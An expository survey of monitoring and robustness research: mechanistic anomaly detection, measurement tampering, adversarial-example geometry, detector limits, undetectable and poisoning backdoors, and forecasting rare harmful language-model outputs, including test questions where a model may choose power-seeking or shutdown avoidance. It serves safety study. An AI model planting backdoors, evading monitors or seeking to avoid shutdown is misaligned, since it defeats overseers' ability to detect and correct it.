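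*Mechanistic anomaly detection* looks for an unusual cause behind an output, even when the input and the output both look normal. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center proposed it in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). In the standard example, an AI system guards a vault where a camera points at a diamond. Normally, the screen shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, the screen looks the same, but the photograph is now the cause.

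The proposed monitor works in three steps:

1. Engineers collect a set of trusted inputs, on which they are confident that nothing is wrong.
2. They find an explanation of why the model gives the outputs it does on those inputs.
3. For a new input, they check whether the same explanation accounts for the output. If it does not, the monitor raises an alarm.

An unfamiliar input can pass this test. If the owner repaints the vault, the picture changes but the diamond on the screen still has its usual cause. The method therefore avoids some of the false alarms that novelty detectors raise. However, it misses errors that a model makes for its usual reasons. A classifier that recognises boats by the water around them will call a floating crate a boat because of the water, as it does with real boats. The method also would not flag a car for rolling through a stop sign if the car did the same at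 every stop sign in the trusted set.

Completely explaining a large network's behaviour is extremely hard, so experiments have used substitutes, such as statistics of the network's internal activity. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four text datasets in which several measurements indicate that something happened. The task is to distinguish cases where it really happened from cases where someone tampered with the measurements. Their best techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell well short of perfect detection.

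In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A detector that had learned the models' internal activity on truthful answers scored higher here, flagging the untruthful ones with an AUROC of 0.95. This problem is easier than the vault because the name is visible in the prompt, so a detector could do well by detecting the unfamiliar name, without identifying any change in how the model reached its answer.

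EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested more elaborate methods in its *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* (2024). These methods estimated how much each internal component contributed to an answer, which comes closer to identifying the reason for it. None consistently beat simpler detectors that used only the pattern of internal activity. Detection improved when the researchers scored whole batches of inputs together, but batch scoring is better suited to auditing past behaviour than to stopping a single bad action before it happens.

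## Adversarial inputs that look ordinary

An *adversarial input* is an input chosen to make a system err. For an image classifier, it is usually an ordinary photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. Random testing reveals little about such inputs, because an attacker searches for the rare failures that random tests miss. A likelihood filter could still catch them if the attacker's changes moved the photograph into a low-density region.

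Song and colleagues (2017) proposed in *PixelDefend* that pictures altered to fool a classifier usually have low likelihoods under a generative model trained on clean pictures. They trained a PixelCNN on CIFAR-10, then altered test photographs to fool a separate classifier, changing each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The altered photographs had systematically lower likelihoods than the clean ones. To test a new picture, they ranked its likelihood among those of the *N* training pictures. If *T* training pictures have a likelihood no higher than the new one's, the chance that a clean picture would rank that low or lower is (*T* + 1)/(*N* + 1). With 50,000 training pictures and *T* at 49, that chance is about one in 1,000.

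The test worked best against attacks that made larger changes. It also flagged photographs with random noise of the same size, although that noise reduced the classifier's accuracy much less. As with the noisy runway images, low likelihood was therefore a sign that an image had been altered rather than that the classifier would get it wrong. A type of model that assigns higher likelihood to house numbers than to its own training photographs can still detect tiny changes, probably because its likelihood depends heavily on how well each pixel can be predicted from its neighbours, and noise makes that prediction harder.

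Song and colleagues also tried to repair altered pictures by replacing each colour value with the most probable one within a small range. Against the strongest attack they tried, this raised the classifier's accuracy from 32 to 70 per cent. However, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports a stronger attack that cut accuracy to 9 per cent.

### Errors among ordinary data

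Real pictures occupy a thin, curved surface, called the *data manifold*, within the space of all possible pictures. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset for which they knew this surface exactly. Each picture showed a letter from A to J in one of 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, slanted, resized and rotated. When they attacked individual pixels, the genuine picture closest to the result was almost always the original letter, which means the attack had left the surface at nearly a right angle.

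The researchers then attacked the settings instead of the pixels, adjusting a letter's position, slant, size and rotation until the classifier misread it. The random process that made the training data could have produced any of these pictures. These errors were harder to find than those caused by pixel attacks. As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 pictures, the classifier made fewer errors on ordinary test pictures and attacks on the settings succeeded less often, but the success rate of pixel attacks barely changed.

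Attacks along the surface therefore seem to find ordinary mistakes sooner than chance would. A density filter can't remove these mistakes without also rejecting ordinary letters. The evidence from real pictures is less clear, because Stutz and colleagues had to approximate the surface with a generative model, and the link to ordinary errors was weaker for pictures of clothing. Fluent text can also pass a likelihood filter and still cause an error.

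Recent work supports both views of where adversarial inputs lie. *GeoDetect* (2026) found that attacks on models that connect pictures with text push a picture's internal representation in directions that are rare among clean pictures. *NatADiff* (2025) used an image generator to make natural-looking adversarial pictures, whose features fall between those of the true class and the wrong one. These findings are compatible because altering a photograph's pixels and generating a new picture are different attacks, so a filter that catches the altered photographs may miss the generated pictures.

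### Rare errors close to every point

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task in which errors cannot be detected from density. A network had to decide which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point came from. Points were drawn uniformly from each sphere, so a misclassified point has the same density as a correctly classified point on the same sphere, and a test for the typical set cannot separate them either.

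After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones, so its error rate is below about one in 7 million, with 95 per cent confidence. The researchers then searched for errors by starting at random points on the inner sphere and moving along it in small steps that increased the network's loss. On average, they found an error at a distance of 0.18 from the starting point. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) explains that two random points on this sphere are typically about 1.41 apart. The closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

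A simpler network shows how errors can be both rare and close. It computes

α₁*z*₁² + α₂*z*₂² + … + α₅₀₀*z*₅₀₀²,

where the *z* values are the point's coordinates after a rotation and the α values are weights set by training. It assigns the point to the inner sphere if the sum is below 1. For a point on the inner sphere, the squared coordinates add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the α values. The network is perfect only if every α lies between 0.59 and 1.

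After training on a million points, more than half of the α weights were outside that range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million samples. A random point has small values in nearly all its coordinates, so the errors in the weights average out. If the average weight is 0.8, the sum for a random point on the inner sphere is close to 0.8, and the network classifies it correctly. The network misclassifies a point lying along an axis with a weight of 1.2, but random sampling almost never produces such a point. With unlimited training data, the same network learned 500 correct weights and classified every point correctly.

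### Why the errors must be close

If a network does make errors on the inner sphere, geometry limits how far they can be from the other points. Let μ be the share of the sphere that the network misclassifies and *n* the number of dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues prove that the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √*n*,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a bell curve exceeds with probability μ. For an error region covering 1 per cent of a sphere in 500 dimensions, the argument runs as follows:

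1. The 500 squared coordinates of a point add up to 1, so each averages 1/500. Any one coordinate of a random point nearly follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045.
2. Of all regions with a given area, the one furthest from other points on average is a cap, which is the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut.
3. A bell curve exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1 per cent of the time. The cap therefore begins only 2.33 × 0.045, or about 0.104, above the equator.
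4. Nearly all points lie close to the equator, so their average distance from the cap is about 0.10.

On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, a cap covering 1 per cent of the surface is about 1.2 from a random point on average. In 500 dimensions, even very rare errors must be close:

| Share of the sphere misclassified | Greatest possible average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
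| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.21 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.28 |

Cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million only doubles the greatest possible average distance from an input to the nearest error. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three different designs and found that their errors were about as far away as this limit allows. At the same error rate, a badly designed network would therefore be little easier to attack than a good one.

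### Do real pictures meet the assumptions?

The proof requires data spread evenly in every direction, and real pictures are not spread that way. Handwritten digits in MNIST have 784 pixels but vary mostly along about 100 directions. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that covers 1 per cent of the digits and lies 6.59 from a digit on average. An ordinary network misclassified 0.7 per cent of digits, yet its errors were only 1.3 away. The geometry of the digits therefore does not force errors to be so close, and better training can move them further away. For a network that other researchers had trained on adversarial inputs, the estimated distance to an error was 5.0, even though the network misclassified 1.4 per cent of ordinary digits.

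*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends the geometric argument to pictures whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. For any class that the classifier assigns to less than half of all possible pictures, the chance that a picture is either misclassified already or within a distance ε of a different label is at least

1 − *U* × e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

where *U* is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere. If the class were spread evenly over all possible pictures, *U* would be 1, and a change of length 1 would be enough for at least 99.3 per cent of them. In a CIFAR-10 picture, that is a change of about 5 steps out of 255 in each colour value. But if *U* is 1,000, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing.

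In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption using the same pictures at several resolutions. As the resolution rose, the region occupied by each class shrank exponentially relative to the space of possible pictures, so *U* became very large and the theorem no longer applied. Attacks still became easier at higher resolutions. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not a proof that robust image classifiers are impossible.

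In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) look for the cause in the networks. They measured the region of pictures that a network confidently assigns to one class, such as cats. Natural pictures of a CIFAR-10 class vary along about 20 dimensions, but the region for a standard network extends along about 3,060 of the 3,072 available. It fills so much of the space that almost any picture is close to it. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had regions with fewer dimensions, but even the regions of the most robust networks had far more dimensions than natural pictures do.

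This is a correlation, and the sampling method may partly produce it. The researchers sampled each region by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network was confident. If the region lies close to most noise, the samples need little adjustment and keep nearly all the noise's dimensions, so the number of dimensions is partly a measure of the distance to the region. The results still show that standard networks confidently label a great deal of noise that resembles no training picture. A good density filter could reject that noise, but not the misread letters from Stutz and colleagues.

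### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

Designers often hope that a system can detect an altered picture even when it can't classify it. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that this gains less than it seems to. Suppose a detector labels a clean picture correctly. If an attacker changes the picture by up to a distance ε, the detector either rejects the result or still labels it correctly. One can then build a classifier that never rejects anything and withstands changes of up to ε/2:

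1. Run the detector on the incoming picture. If the detector accepts it, use the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all pictures within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and use that label.

The search always succeeds, because the original picture is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any accepted picture the search finds is within ε/2 of the altered one, and so within ε of the original. The detector must therefore have labelled it correctly. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust to changes of ε/2 yields a detector robust to changes of ε.

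The search would take far too long in practice, so the proof is mainly useful for checking whether a claim is plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than any known at the time. One detector was supposed to handle 75 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under changes of length 2.9. This implies a slow classifier that is 75 per cent accurate under changes of length 1.45, when the best known classifier was 30 per cent accurate.

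Such a classifier might be possible with unlimited computation, but nobody knew how to use extra computation to gain that much robustness, so the claim was probably wrong. Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that were not designed to evade them, and researchers later broke many of them. Likewise, designers who say that a likelihood filter stops all small alterations are also claiming to have nearly solved robust classification.

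### Planted flaws that nobody can find

An attacker who trains the system can add errors as well as search for existing ones. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change a decision by slightly altering the application. The company could then sell approvals by telling customers which minor digits to change in the amount they request.

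Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results, which give different guarantees:

- Any classifier can have a backdoor based on a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Seeing some triggering inputs does not help an outsider make new ones. However, somebody who inspects the classifier's code might notice the part that checks signatures.
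- For a simple type of network with one hidden layer, the trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. No efficient method can then distinguish the network from an honest one, even with access to all its weights and training data. But an outsider who sees one ordinary input and its triggering version can work out the key.

Both results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions. The signature backdoor requires functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and the random-number backdoor requires certain problems about grids of points to be hard to solve.

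The inputs that trigger a backdoor must together have almost no probability under the ordinary data, since otherwise the backdoor would noticeably change the classifier's accuracy. But an individual triggering input need not have low density. A request for $20,000.37 is as ordinary as one for $20,000.41, so a density model of loan applications would probably flag neither, even if one of them activated the backdoor.

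The results also limit what an inspector can certify. Even if a training method existed that produced perfectly robust classifiers, a dishonest trainer could produce one that looked the same but had an adversarial input close to every ordinary input. The bank could supply the random numbers and check every step of the training, but this would not work if the company also designed the method. The bank could instead add random noise to copies of each application and average the decisions. That protects against alterations up to a known size, but larger ones may get around it.

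A trainer who can influence a model only by mislabelling some of its training examples has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that the model must then learn the triggering condition from examples. A defender with as many correctly labelled examples could learn it by running the same training, so the attacker cannot install a condition that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. The backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this limit because they do not rely on labels. Kaneko also assumes that the defender already has examples of triggering inputs, and getting them may be the hardest part of the defence.

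### Failures without an attacker

A widely used system will eventually meet its own rare errors. If it fails on one ordinary query in a million, the chance of at least one failure in a million independent queries is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 per cent.

If a system fails on one query in a million, the chance of at least one failure reaches 95 per cent after three million queries, and a service that answers a billion queries a day would fail about 1,000 times a day. A test of 1,000 queries would have a 99.9 per cent chance of finding no failures. A filter for unfamiliar inputs would not help if the failing queries come from the same distribution as the rest.

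In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from small tests. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a query that got a safe answer may get a harmful one when repeated. They therefore estimate each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, which can be measurable even if nobody has yet seen the query fail. They can estimate it by sampling many answers, or directly calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer.

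Most of the danger often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that only one query in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues use *extreme value theory*, the statistics of unusually large observations, to argue that −ln *Q*(*n*) should follow a power law in *n*. They fit this law to the ten riskiest queries in a test and extend it to larger numbers. Suppose, for example, that −ln *Q*(*n*) halves with every tenfold increase in *n*:

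| One query in | −ln *Q* | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 20 | 2 in a billion |
| 1,000 (tested) | 10 | 0.005% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 8% |

In this example, 1,000 test queries would give a developer little reason to worry, but the worst of 100,000 queries would produce the behaviour about one time in 12.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models of the time, using up to 100,000 generated queries that sought dangerous chemical or biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72 per cent were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.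 Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

In another experiment, which involved no attempt at misuse, the researchers generated 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model ordinary jobs in areas such as sales and medicine. They then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power or avoid shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. A model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do in a real job.

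The forecasts depend on only ten queries from each test, so an unusual sample can distort them. Jones and colleagues checked them only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, because generating billions of queries would have cost too much. They assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but that distribution may change if users find new applications or attackers adapt to the model.
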